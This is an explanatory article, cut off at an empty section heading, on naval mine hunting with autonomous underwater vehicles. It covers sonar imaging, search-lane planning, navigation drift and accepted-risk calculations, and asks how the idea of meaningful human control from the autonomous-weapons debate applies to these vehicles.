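# Meaningful human control of autonomous underwater vehicles in naval mine countermeasures

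## Mine hunting with autonomous underwater vehicles and the idea of meaningful human control

Mine countermeasures are what navies do to reduce the danger from naval mines, explosive devices that armed forces leave in the water to sink or damage ships. Navies increasingly do this work with autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), untethered robot submarines that carry out a mission without continuous commands from an operator. An AUV may spend hours scanning the seabed with sonar, and for most of that time nobody on the surface can see what it is recording. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand and influence an autonomous system well enough to answer for what it does. The idea grew out of arguments about armed robots, and it is somewhat awkward to apply to an unarmed survey vehicle.

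Navies want these vehicles partly because they are short of ships. Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* that the US Navy had only four Avenger-class minesweepers left, all stationed in Japan, in a year when Iran had laid mines along the Strait of Hormuz.

### Mines, and why navies hunt them

A bottom mine is a heavy case that lies on the seabed. If it sinks partly or completely into soft mud or sand, it becomes a buried mine. A moored mine floats at a set depth on a cable attached to an anchor. These categories, used in the U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps' *Mine Warfare* (1996), still hold, though the equipment it describes is now outdated. According to the manual, bottom mines can carry larger charges than moored mines because their cases need not float, and they work best against surface ships in water less than about 200 feet (60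 metres) deep.

The oldest mines explode when a ship touches them. Influence mines explode when their sensors detect a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise, or the drop in water pressure under its hull.

Minesweeping deals with all the mines in a strip of water at once, without locating them first. A ship or helicopter tows a wire that cuts mooring cables, or gear that imitates a ship to set off influence mines at a safe distance. Some mines resist sweeping. A bottom mine has no cable to cut. A ship counter can keep a mine from firing until several ships or sweeps have passed, and a delay clock can keep it inert for as long as a year. In 1996 the US Navy had no gear for sweeping mines with pressure sensors.

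Mine hunting means locating mines one by one, and it works regardless of how the firing mechanism is set. It is also safer for the crew than sweeping, because sonar can detect a mine before the ship comes within range of the mine's sensors, whereas a sweeping ship usually has to pass over or near the mine first. The manual's rule was therefore to hunt where conditions allow and sweep elsewhere. Sweeping is still used because burial, a cluttered seabed and mine cases that return a weak echo all make hunting harder. When the Royal Navy brought its new uncrewed sweeping system into service, one of its commanders told Naval Technology that the system restored the ability to counter sophisticated mines that sonar has trouble detecting.

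### The four steps of mine hunting

Detection is the first step, in which an operator or software marks an object in the sonar data as worth attention. The object is then called a contact, and it may or may not be a mine. Classification sorts contacts into mine-like and not mine-like, usually with a higher-resolution sonar or a view from another angle. Identification determines whether the object is a mine and, if possible, which type, normally with a camera or a diver. Neutralisation makes the mine harmless, usually with an explosive charge.

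The 1996 manual lists a fifth step, localisation, between classification and identification, which requires the contact's position to a thousandth of a minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly two metres. Shorter accounts fold this step into classification, but it matters because a diver may not find a mine if the vehicle recorded its position wrongly. Under the manual, a contact that the operator cannot confidently call harmless stays mine-like until identification proves otherwise.

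AUVs now do much of the detecting and classifying. *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), a company press release in Seapower Magazine, describes the REMUS 620, an AUV that searches for possible mines with a sonar that images the seabed from several angles. Britain has received three sets of SeaCat vehicles and is training crews on them, according to the Royal Navy's *Minehunting course gives sailors the edge in using uncrewed equipment* (2026).

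AUVs identified mines by sonar and video in an Australian exercise in 2024, as Glenn notes in *Eight autonomous underwater vehicles with mine and mine countermeasure capabilities*, but the more usual tool for identification is a remotely operated vehicle on a cable. It can hover in front of the object while an operator watches live video. Tethered vehicles also do much of the neutralising. One system described in Armada International's *Beating the Minefield With Autonomous Countermeasures* carries up to three charges, and the operator confirms the mine on camera before the vehicle places a charge. Divers also still identify and neutralise mines, with a depth limit of 200 feet in normal use, according to the 1996 manual. Eight AUVs took part alongside clearance divers in the October 2026 edition of the Australian exercise.

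These later steps are slow. The US Navy's tethered vehicle of the 1990s needed an average of 30 to 45 minutes per contact. At that pace, checking a hundred harmless rocks classified as mine-like would take 50 to 75 hours.

The cable is the vehicle's most important feature for human control because it carries live pictures up and commands down. It also keeps the vehicle within a cable's length of a ship or boat. According to Armada International, underwater data links are too poor for an operator to command a distant vehicle directly, so a vehicle without a cable needs more autonomy.

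In an intermediate arrangement, an uncrewed boat tows the sonar. The boat's antennas are above water, so it can transmit while it works. The Franco-British system made by Thales sends about a terabyte of sonar data per mission day to an operations centre in real time. Rowley and Cates, in *Embracing an Unmanned Solution for the U.S. Navy's Mine Warfare Renaissance*, propose a similar design, in which software picks out likely mines and a person checks them during the search. (Both work for companies that make parts of it.) A submerged AUV has no comparable link, so "uncrewed mine hunting" covers systems with quite different control problems, of which the AUV's is the hardest.

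### How sonar makes an image

A sonar emits a short pulse of sound, called a ping, and records the echoes. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that arrives after *t* seconds comes from 1,500 × *t* / 2 metres away, or 75 metres for a tenth of a second. Side-scan sonar sends pings to the left and right of the vehicle, in beams that are narrow along the direction of travel and tall vertically. Each ping gives one line of the image, with brightness showing the strength of the echo at each distance. As the vehicle moves forward and keeps pinging, the lines form an image of the seabed, much as a flatbed scanner copies a page line by line.

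A mine lying on the seabed typically leaves two marks in such an image. Its hard case returns a strong echo, which appears as a bright patch. The case also blocks the sound, so the strip of seabed behind it returns nothing and appears as a dark shadow. The shadow is often the more informative of the two, since it preserves something of the object's outline and gives its height. If the sonar is at height *H* above a flat seabed, and an object at horizontal distance *x* casts a shadow of length *s*, then similar triangles give the object's height as

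*h* = *H* × *s* / (*x* + *s*).

If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed and the object is 40 metres away, a 2.1-metre shadow means the object is about half a metre tall. A fully buried mine casts no such shadow. Finding one requires other kinds of sonar, generally at lower frequencies that penetrate the sediment. Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* describes an American AUV, Knifefish, that carries such sonar.

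Ordinary side-scan sonar loses detail with range because its beam spreads. The beam's width at distance *r* is roughly *r* × λ / *L*, where λ is the wavelength of the sound and *L* is the length of the sonar's array. At 400 kilohertz the wavelength is just under 4 millimetres, so a half-metre array has a beam about 75 centimetres wide at 100 metres. At that distance, a small mine looks like a smudge in the image. A longer array would narrow the beam, but a small vehicle has no room for one.

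Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by combining the echoes from many successive pings as though one very long array had received them all at once. A more distant point on the seabed stays in the beam for longer, so more pings contribute to its image, which compensates for the beam's spreading. In the ideal case, resolution along the track stays at about half the length of a single sonar element at any distance. According to Armada International, the sonar on the A18-M, a French AUV, has a resolution of 3 by 3 centimetres, enough to classify irregular objects about 50 centimetres across.

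However, the processing requires knowing the sonar's position at each ping to within a fraction of a wavelength. If currents disturb the vehicle's motion, its images can be blurred, and its operators may not discover this until it returns.

### One mission from plan to review

Planners first mark the search area on a chart, lay out the tracks, and choose the vehicle's speed, height above the seabed and sonar settings. They also set limits, such as a maximum depth or zones to keep out of, and specify what the vehicle should do if something fails, such as abandon the search and surface. Somebody with authority has to decide how much risk of missed mines is acceptable, because that determines how thorough the search must be. People exercise most of their control over the next several hours through these settings.

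A crew then puts the vehicle into the water from a ship, a small boat or a quay. The vehicle takes a satellite position fix at the surface, and the crew run their last checks before it dives. Satellite signals do not reach it under water, so it estimates its position from motion sensors and a small sonar that measures its speed over the seabed. The error in this estimate grows as the vehicle travels. For example, an error of 0.1 per cent of the distance travelled is 20 metres after 20 kilometres. The vehicle can surface for a new fix, but this takes time and makes it easier to detect.

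Underwater, the vehicle usually runs back and forth in parallel lines. An acoustic link may carry short status messages, but the full sonar record stays on board until the vehicle returns. The A18-M can stay out for up to 24 hours, so a mine it records in the first hour may go unseen by any person for most of a day.

After recovering the vehicle, the crew copy its data for post-mission analysis. Analysts go through the images, often with automatic target recognition software that marks mine-like objects. If the route has been surveyed before, they can compare the new images with the earlier survey. The 1996 manual recommends such surveys in peacetime, so that ships can skip contacts already in the archive and concentrate on new ones. Analysts also need the vehicle's logs, which record whether it kept to its tracks and whether the sonar worked throughout. The analysis produces a list of contacts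 for a tethered vehicle or a diver to inspect, may lead to a second mission to fill gaps, and eventually leads to a judgement on whether ships may pass.

### Where meaningful human control comes from

In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of the UK government's policy on armed drones. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described a drone that finds possible targets and reports them to a supervisor. It added that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. If one government could hold both positions, its promise of "human control" ruled out little. Article 36 called for a treaty requiring *meaningful* human control over each individual attack.

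It named three minimum requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need enough information about the target area, the likely effects of the weapon, and why the system suggested this object. A human must start the attack by a positive act. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

Article 36 observed in the paper that somebody always sets certain parameters of a fully autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone is clearly not sufficient human control. The remark is relevant to AUVs because setting parameters is most of what their operators do before a dive, but it was about attacks, and an AUV on a sonar search attacks nothing. Article 36 also discussed automatic weapons already in service, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns. It reported the argument that their use is lawful because operators understand how the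 sensors work and limit where and for how long the weapons operate, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits must be. A mine-hunting crew's position is much closer to that of these operators. Whether such prior control can be enough, or only real-time control will do, remains in dispute.

Supporters of meaningful human control want it to catch mistakes that a machine would miss. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to obey the rules that protect civilians, as Anews reports in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Supporters also want human control to ensure that somebody answers for the result, and to serve a moral purpose. Article 36 argued that the laws of war depend on people who make moral judgements and could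 have chosen otherwise, so better software could never fully replace them. The first two purposes apply to mine hunting almost unchanged, but the moral one has little to do with imaging the seabed with sonar.

Nobody has settled what "meaningful human control" requires. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the phrase soon stopped specifying what humans should control. Article 36 had written of control over individual attacks, but others began to use the phrase alone, which could equally mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions. The ambiguity is worse for an AUV, because control could mean control over the vehicle's movements, the quality of the search, or the decision to call the water safe. The word "meaningful" is also imprecise. A later Article 36 paper, which the Australian Army Research Centre quotes, treats "significant",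 "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as terms for the same or similar ideas.

In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

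### Two places where harm can arise

Most mine-hunting AUVs carry sonar and sometimes a camera, but no explosives. If one breaks down, the most likely loss is the vehicle itself.

The serious danger from a survey vehicle is a missed mine. If the sonar fails to detect a mine, or the software or an analyst overlooks it, a commander may open the channel and a ship may sail in. Rowley and Cates recall that mines severely damaged three American warships, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, the *Tripoli* and the *Princeton*. Although people's lives depend on the search, nobody except whoever laid the mine has attacked anything, so a standard written for individual attacks does not obviously apply.

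Disposal is different because the vehicle uses an explosive charge. The object may turn out not to be a mine, or a diver may be in the water nearby. Detonation can be risky even when the object is correctly identified. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps manual describes towing a mine elsewhere when an explosion could damage pipelines, wellheads or docks. The debate over autonomous weapons and the rules on the use of force therefore apply more directly to disposal, although the intended target is a weapon and not a person.

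Currently, one machine usually finds mines and another destroys them, with a human decision in between. In Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis*, some US Navy officers ask for single uncrewed vehicles that can do both and can identify a mine on board without conferring with headquarters.

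## Setting the search pattern

Before launch, the operator translates an order to search an area into a list of waypoints for the vehicle, with a height above the seabed, a speed and a sonar setting for each leg. Most of these choices trade time against image quality or certainty about position.

The vehicle usually follows long, parallel lanes, running each in the opposite direction to the last, like someone mowing a lawn. Deen (2017), in *Autonomous Coverage Path Planning For AUVs Considering Location Uncertainty*, gave two reasons for this pattern. Sonar images are far better when the vehicle travels straight than when it curves. The error in its estimated position also grows more slowly, because some of the error from one lane cancels on the next.

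### Boundary and lane direction

The operator first draws the boundary of the search area on a chart. The vehicle needs room to turn outside this boundary because images taken during a turn are poor. If a shoreline or another vehicle's working area is in the way, the lanes have to stop short and the ends of the search area get worse coverage.

In a rectangular box, lanes parallel to the long side need the fewest turns. With lanes 100 metres apart, a box of 2 by 5 kilometres takes either 20 lanes of 5 kilometres, with 19 turns, or 50 lanes of 2 kilometres, with 49 turns. The lanes total 100 kilometres in either case.

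The seabed may justify choosing the slower lane direction. Sand ripples cast sonar shadows that can hide a mine, and the shadows are worst when the sound travels across the crests. Because the sonar points sideways, lanes that cross the ripples send the sound along the crests, which reduces the shadows. Yordanova and Gips (2020) write in *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* that changing lane direction can also make coverage more even on a slope.

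Currents also affect the choice of lane direction. To hold a straight lane across a current, the vehicle has to point partly upstream and travel slightly sideways, or "crab". If its speed through the water is *v* and the current across the lane is *c*, the crab angle is arcsin(*c* / *v*). For a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second in a cross-current of half a metre per second, the angle is about 19 degrees. Crabbing skews the image, and synthetic aperture sonar may stop working properly at around 20 degrees. Lanes along the current avoid crabbing, but the vehicle then covers the ground at 1 metre per second one way and 2 the other, so two 5-kilometre lanes take 125 minutes instead of the 111 they would take in still water.

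### Height, speed and range

Sonar shadows are longer when the vehicle is close to the seabed, which helps an analyst recognise a mine. In the earlier example, a half-metre object 40 metres away cast a 2.1-metre shadow when the sonar was 10 metres above the seabed. At 20 metres, the shadow would be only about 1 metre. Extra height also tends to widen the strip under the vehicle that the sonar cannot image. However, a low vehicle has less room to clear rocks and wrecks.

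Speed and range together determine the spacing between lines in the sonar image. A simple side-scan sonar produces one line per ping and waits for the echo from its maximum range before it sends the next. At a range of 75 metres, the wait is a tenth of a second, and a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time, so about three pings hit a half-metre mine. If the operator doubles either the speed or the range, the lines are 30 centimetres apart and only one or two pings hit the mine.

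The range setting determines only how long the sonar listens for echoes. The operator has to estimate how far away the sonar can still show a mine clearly, which depends on the water and the seabed. A longer range setting allows wider lanes and a shorter mission, so operators may be tempted to set it high.

### The gap beneath the vehicle

Side-looking sonar cannot produce a useful image of the seabed directly below it. In Yordanova and Gips's trials with MUSCLE, a NATO research AUV, this blind area extended 40 metres to each side, so every lane left a strip 80 metres wide uncovered down its middle. Some vehicles carry an extra sonar to fill the gap. Otherwise, a neighbouring lane has to cover it.

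The standard solution is to run lanes in pairs, with each lane close enough to its partner to image the partner's blind strip. Suppose the sonar covers the seabed from *r*<sub>min</sub> to *r*<sub>max</sub> on each side. The blind strip is 2*r*<sub>min</sub> wide, and the band that the sonar covers on one side is *r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub> wide. The band has to be at least as wide as the strip, so

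*r*<sub>max</sub> ≥ 3 × *r*<sub>min</sub>.

For MUSCLE, that means a range of at least 120 metres. If conditions reduce the range below that, pairs of lanes no longer cover the gap, and the planner needs a different layout.

### An illustrative search of 2 by 5 kilometres

In the same box, a vehicle runs lanes along the long side at 1.5 metres per second. Its sonar covers the seabed from 10 to 75 metres on each side of the vehicle. These numbers are illustrative. Planners count coverage in looks, where a look is one pass in which the sonar has a usable view of a given spot.

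A search with lanes 100 metres apart needs 20 lanes, or 100 kilometres of travel, which takes about 18.5 hours without turns. Between two neighbouring lanes, the first covers the seabed from 10 to 75 metres and the second from 25 to 90 metres, both measured from the first lane. Both cover the middle 50 metres, only one covers the 15 metres on either side of that, and neither covers the 10 metres next to each lane. Away from the edges of the box, this leaves 20 per cent of the seabed uncovered.

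Spacing the same 20 lanes in pairs, with gaps that alternate between 60 and 140 metres, can improve coverage. Every spot then gets at least one look in the same 18.5 hours, though fewer spots get two.

| Lane spacing | Lanes | Hours without turns | No look | One look | Two or more looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20 | 18.5 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 60 m and 140 m, alternating | 20 | 18.5 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
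| 75 m | 27 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| 50 m | 40 | 37 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 19 crossings between 20 lanes add at least 20 minutes. The shortest plan is still long for one dive, since Deen put a typical AUV search at 3 to 8 hours. The plan with 50-metre lanes would exceed even the 24-hour endurance of the French A18-M, so the operator would have to split it between several dives or vehicles.

How many looks are enough depends on the chance of detection in each look and on the accepted risk of a missed mine.

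### What trials say about lane spacing

Yordanova and Gips tested lane spacing at sea in September 2019, with MUSCLE in a box of 1,212 by 400 metres off Tellaro in Italy. The sonar recorded nothing beyond 130 metres, but in one experiment they deliberately planned for a range of 145 metres. Because of this 15-metre overestimate, the fixed plan had only seven 400-metre lanes and left 4.4 per cent of the area unseen, in strips between pairs of lanes. When they let the vehicle correct its spacing during the mission, it ran an eighth lane and left 0.18 per cent unseen. Fixed plans based on ranges of 120 and 130 metres also needed eight lanes and left no gaps.

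Operators know this danger and usually choose a conservative range. *AUV Waypoint Re-planning for Optimal Sonar Area Coverage* (Goh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the ordinary survey as equally spaced lanes with a cautious amount of overlap. A conservative range wastes time when conditions turn out to be good, but in a small box it may add no time, because the number of lanes must be a whole number.

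Yordanova and Gips use that slack by choosing the tightest spacing that does not require another lane. This spreads the overlap across the outer part of the sonar's range, where detection is poor. In the experiment planned at 130 metres, the method reduced the estimated chance of missing a target by 4.2 per cent in the worst-covered part of the area, which made up nearly 30 per cent of the data. The average over the whole area did not clearly improve. The gain is modest, but an operator could get much of it before launch by adjusting the spacing on the chart.

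Equal spacing may also be wrong for a seabed that varies. *On optimal AUV track-spacing for underwater mine detection* (Williams, 2010) showed that detection depends on range and seabed type, and used this to design routes that outperformed standard parallel lanes on sonar data from the Baltic. The operator can still fix the whole route before the dive. This allows more human control than replanning under water, because somebody can inspect the exact route and object to it.

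### Staying on the lanes

The calculations so far assume that the vehicle is where it is supposed to be. The paired plan in the example has overlaps of only 5 to 10 metres, so if one lane shifts 10 metres away from the lane it is paired with, a strip of seabed goes unseen.

Errors of that size are realistic. In *An Operational Concept for Correcting Navigation Drift during Sonar Surveys*, Hunter, Connors and Dugelay (2018) modelled MUSCLE's navigation over 19 kilometres. The average final position error was about 40 metres after a straight run, but about 10 metres after six pairs of opposing lanes. To make the model agree with measurements at sea, they had to multiply the manufacturers' error figures by 1.5. A planner who relied on the data sheets would have left too little overlap. Deen's simulated vehicle was much less accurate, with an error of roughly 12 metres after one 300-metre lane.

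A current can also push the vehicle off its lane, and the crew may not know how far. Deen describes a real experiment that compared a search's planned path, the path the vehicle's navigation system recorded, and the path the vehicle actually took. Currents and the limits of the vehicle's steering made the recorded coverage worse than planned. Navigation error made the true coverage worse still. A crew that checked only the navigation record would have missed this second loss of coverage.

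Operators can plan position fixes to limit the error. The vehicle can surface for a satellite fix after every lane, as Deen's did. Surface craft can also send it acoustic fixes, but then operators have to plan the positions of those craft too. *BIND-USBL* (2026) describes a run in which two surface craft were lined up so badly that one of the AUVs received no fixes and strayed 11.1 metres off its lane. Rotating the formation by 30 degrees reduced the error to 1.37 metres with the same equipment.

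Hunter and colleagues proposed correcting drift without outside help by reordering the waypoints so that the vehicle passes over a short stretch of seabed twice at the end of each pair of lanes. Software can then estimate how far the vehicle drifted between passes by matching the two images. In their model, this halved the final error and took about 5 per cent more time, provided that every match succeeded. On recordings from a 2014 sea trial, ordinary image matching worked on all 38 pairs of passes they examined, and a more precise method worked on 25.

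In the example box, their pattern would add only about 13 minutes to the paired plan. But the box's lanes are 5 kilometres long, and in their model the method worked best with lanes of about 1.5 kilometres. On much longer lanes, the vehicle may drift so far that the second pass misses the stretch it was meant to match.

### Second passes from another angle

A cylindrical mine is easier to detect from the side than from the end. Nobody knows in advance which way it is lying, so a second pass from another direction improves the chance of detecting it.

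In *Modelling metrics for mine counter measure operations*, Nguyen and Mirshak (2014) calculated how much varying the sonar's heading between looks improves detection. In the simplest version of their model, detection is certain when the sonar faces the long side of the mine and impossible when it faces the end. Averaged over all orientations, one look has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the mine. For two looks, their formulas give 87.5 per cent if the headings are at right angles, 75 per cent if they are random, and 62.5 per cent if they are the same. The last figure may be too high, since they note that an exact repeat may add no information. With more looks, it is still best to space the headings evenly, but the second look adds the most. Detection of real mines depends less sharply on orientation than in this model, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparison.

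Parallel lanes view a mine along the same line, from one side or the other, so a cylinder that is end-on to the sonar in one lane is end-on in all of them. The 37-hour plan with 50-metre lanes gives every spot two looks, but both are along the same line, which is less valuable than looking from different directions. In roughly the same time, the operator could run the paired lanes along the box and a second set across it, giving every spot two looks at right angles. This would add about 30 turns, and if ripples or a current favoured the first direction, they would probably spoil some of the images from the second.

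The best angle also depends on what the images are for. *Beyond the Flat Seafloor* (2026) reconstructs the shape of the seabed from two side-scan passes. In its simulations, passes in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions worked best, and a right-angle crossing was only a reasonable fallback.

### Planning software

Operators make these choices on a screen, using programs such as SeeByte's SeeTrack. Video Highlight's *IMWTS26 US tu 1230*, an automatic summary of a SeeByte engineer's talk in June 2026, describes a graphical planner that replaces older text-based methods. The operator selects a vehicle, marks the survey area and adjusts settings such as the lane spacing. The engineer said that the company's current tools did not use live environmental data.

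Other navies are learning to use similar programs. *Unmanned underwater vehicles supported during mine countermeasures exercise by HII* (Taylor, 2026) reports that New Zealand and Australian sailors used HII's ODYSSEY planning software with REMUS 300 vehicles, which they launched from beaches during an exercise in New Zealand. The review *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) lists waypoints and map overlays among the established functions of commercial control systems.

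A map of this kind helps operators spot a lane that crosses a wreck or leaves the permitted area, but it is less good at showing why one plan is better than another. Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh are working on that problem. Their 2025 paper, *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots*, presents a tool in which a "task-bot" helps the operator specify the mission. The software then generates a plan, explains it, and lets the operator explore alternatives. They describe the tool as ongoing work and illustrate it with an example walkthrough, so it is too early to say whether operators choose better plans with it.

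People and planning software divide up a mission differently. An operator may think of "the eastern half" or "everything before the tide turns", while the software may have only individual tasks and waypoints. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025), also from Heriot-Watt, describes a method that automatically adds concepts of space and time to the software's model. In a qualitative user study with underwater scenarios, the added concepts helped people express what they wanted and made the software's explanations more relevant. This matters for control before the dive because an operator who cannot put an intention into the planner's terms may settle for whatever plan it offers.

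Simulation can help compare search plans. A plan that looks best in a simplified model may perform badly in the water. In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) therefore generate several plans and run each one in a more detailed simulation before selecting one. *Word2Wave* (Chen, Blow and colleagues, 2024) lets operators program an AUV in ordinary language. Abdullah and colleagues still place language-based mission control at the research stage, partly because designers have not settled how such systems should handle misunderstandings.

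### The same lanes in different water

An approved pattern determines where the vehicle goes, within the limits of its navigation, but not what the sonar will show there. Deen reproduces two synthetic aperture sonar images of one site, taken a week apart by the same AUV. The usable range was between 55 and 70 metres in one image and about 150 metres in the other. Deen attributes the difference entirely to conditions in the water.

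If the usable range in the example box fell from 75 to 55 metres after launch, the paired plan, which was supposed to give every spot a look, would leave 30 per cent of the seabed unseen. The plan with 50-metre lanes would still give every spot at least one look, but it would take twice as long as the paired plan. In both cases the vehicle could follow its lanes perfectly and return on schedule, and the crew would have to examine the sonar data to find out how much of the box it had actually searched.

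## Setting the accepted risk of missed mines

A commander who needs a channel opened cannot wait to be certain that every mine is gone. US military orders for mine countermeasures operations therefore specify an acceptable risk, along with an objective and an area. Planners use that risk to calculate how many times to search each part of the area, which determines the lane spacing and hours at sea.

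In *Evaluation of mine threat*, a study for NATO's undersea research centre, Redmayne (1996) defined risk as the probability that a ship sets off a mine and suffers a stated level of damage. That level is usually damage that forces the ship to abandon its mission, so a 1 per cent risk usually means a 1 per cent chance of such damage, not of sinking. Commanders also set a limit on the risk to the mine hunters. Sending an AUV removes most of that risk but does not by itself reduce the risk to the ships that follow.

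### From looks to a clearance level

The calculation starts with *p*, the probability that a single look detects a mine. If looks are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.8, one look detects 80 per cent of mines, two detect 96 per cent and three detect 99.2 per cent.

The clearance level, *P*, is the estimated probability that a mine in the searched area has been found and dealt with. It is an average over the whole area, including any seabed the sonar did not cover. In the 2 by 5 kilometre box, lanes 100 metres apart gave no look to 20 per cent of the seabed, one look to 30 per cent and two to 50 per cent. The probability of clearing a mine is 0.8 with one look and 0.96 with two, so *P* is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.72. Lanes 50 metres apart give two looks to 40 per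 cent of the seabed and three to the rest, which raises *P* to about 0.98.

These figures hold only if the crew correctly classifies, finds again and destroys every mine the AUV detects. If any of these steps fails for one detected mine in ten, the 0.98 drops to 0.88.

For comparison, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the Second World War what a searcher achieves by wandering over an area at random:

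*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*wL*/*A*</sup>,

where *w* is the effective width of the searched strip, *L* the distance travelled and *A* the area. The example sonar images 130 metres of seabed at *p* = 0.8, so *w* is 104 metres. Over 100 kilometres, random wandering would clear 65 per cent of the mines, against 72 per cent for the 100-metre lanes. Over 200 kilometres it would clear 88 per cent, against 98. The orderly pattern is worth more in a thorough search, because a random searcher spends more and more of its time on seabed it has already seen.

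### From missed mines to the first ship

Nobody knows how many mines are in the box. A simple way to handle this is to treat the number as Poisson-distributed, which suits objects scattered independently of one another, with a mean of λ. The search then leaves an average of

λ(1 − *P*)

mines. If λ is 5, the 100-metre lanes leave 1.4 mines on average and the 50-metre lanes leave 0.10.

Suppose that a ship running the length of the box is in danger from any mine within 50 metres of its track. The dangerous strip is 100 metres wide in a box 2,000 metres wide, so each remaining mine has a 5 per cent chance of lying in it. Redmayne gives the standard formula for a known number of mines, *i*, as 1 − (1 − *W*/*C*)<sup>*i*</sup>, where *W* is the width of the dangerous strip and *C* the width of the channel. Five mines give 22.6 per cent. With a Poisson-distributed number, the risk to the first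 ship is

1 − e<sup>−λ(1 − *P*)*W*/*C*</sup>,

or 22.1 per cent before any search.

| Lane spacing | Hours without turns | Clearance level | Mines left on average | Risk to the first ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 0% | 5 | 22% |
| 100 m | 18.5 | 72% | 1.4 | 6.8% |
| 60 m and 140 m, alternating | 18.5 | 85% | 0.76 | 3.7% |
| 75 m | 25 | 92% | 0.41 | 2.0% |
| 50 m | 37 | 98% | 0.10 | 0.5% |

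A planner reads the table from right to left. For small risks, the clearance level needed to meet an accepted risk *R* is roughly 1 − *RC*/(λ*W*). If the commander accepts a 5 per cent risk, the search must clear 80 per cent of the mines, which the paired lanes do in 18.5 hours. If the commander accepts only 1 per cent, the search must clear 96 per cent, and only the 37-hour plan achieves that. Choosing the lower risk therefore doubles the time in the water, even though the commander does not set the lane spacing.

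In this calculation, "residual risk" means the danger that missed mines pose to shipping. On the residual risk maps that Yordanova and Gips made from their sea trials, it means the chance at each spot that every look would miss a mine if one were there. A spot can have a high value on such a map and still be harmless, because nobody laid a mine there or no ship will pass near it.

Redmayne's figures can mislead in a similar way. The study's "threat" figure assumes that ten mines remain in the channel and reflects only where they are likely to be, whereas risk also accounts for how likely it is that the mines remain. In one test case, ten minesweeping runs concentrate on the centreline of a channel 1,000 metres wide, and the calculated threat to the first ship is 9.0 per cent. In another, 24 runs spread evenly across the whole channel, and the threat is 33.7 per cent. The larger effort appears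 to leave the channel nearly four times as dangerous because any mines remaining after the concentrated sweep are likely to be mostly near the edges, away from the ships. A commander needs to know whether a briefing slide shows threat or risk.

The risk to later ships also matters. A mine whose ship counter is set to three lets two ships pass and endangers the third, and a sonar survey does not normally run the counter down. Redmayne therefore extended the method to a series of ships. In the concentrated case, the threat falls slowly from 9.0 per cent for the first ship to 6.1 per cent for the tenth, so accepting a 9 per cent risk to the first ship means accepting an expected total of 0.75 casualties across all ten.

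### Mines that no number of looks will find

Clearance in real searches stops rising well short of 100 per cent, although the formula for independent looks implies that an AUV can reach any level with enough passes. Suppose that a tenth of the mines in the box have sunk into the mud beyond the sonar's reach. The search with 50-metre lanes then clears 88 per cent of the mines instead of 98, leaves 0.59 mines on average instead of 0.10, and exposes the first ship to a risk of 2.9 per cent instead of 0.5. Even an endless search would leave half a mine on average and a risk of about 2.5 per cent.

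The same burial raises the risk after the 100-metre lanes only from 6.8 to 8.4 per cent. So the mistake is proportionally largest for the most careful search, which gives the low figure a commander is most inclined to trust. The sonar images might not reveal the mistake, since an undetected buried mine looks like ordinary seabed.

Burial is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that looks at the same mine tend to fail together. A mine that is half sunk or tucked behind a rock on the first pass is usually still so on the second, and the same software or the same tired analyst may examine both images. If *p* varies from mine to mine, the probability that two looks both miss is

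(1 − *p̄*)<sup>2</sup> + Var(*p*),

where *p̄* is the average detection probability and Var(*p*) its variance across the mines. Suppose that half the mines are certain to be detected in any look and the other half have a 60 per cent chance. The average is still 0.8, but two looks detect 92 per cent of mines and not 96. That doubles the number missed.

A planner can sometimes use the dependence between looks to improve performance. In Nguyen and Mirshak's model of a cylindrical mine, two looks at right angles do better than the independence formula predicts, because the second works well for the mine orientations where the first works poorly. Two looks along the same heading do worse than predicted, so a plan that records only the number of looks doesn't show whether the formula is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

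Norway's experience in the Oslo fjord suggests how long missed objects can go undetected. *Exploiting performance measures from advanced SAS systems for autonomous MCM operations* (Sæbø, 2019), a presentation from Norway's defence research establishment, says minehunters "cleared" the wartime British minefields there in the mid-1990s (quotation marks in the original). Later searches found more than 30 new objects, and then several more. The presentation's map has separate symbols for mines, mine-like contacts and other unexploded ordnance, so not all of the objects were necessarily mines.

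### How the seabed changes the detection probability

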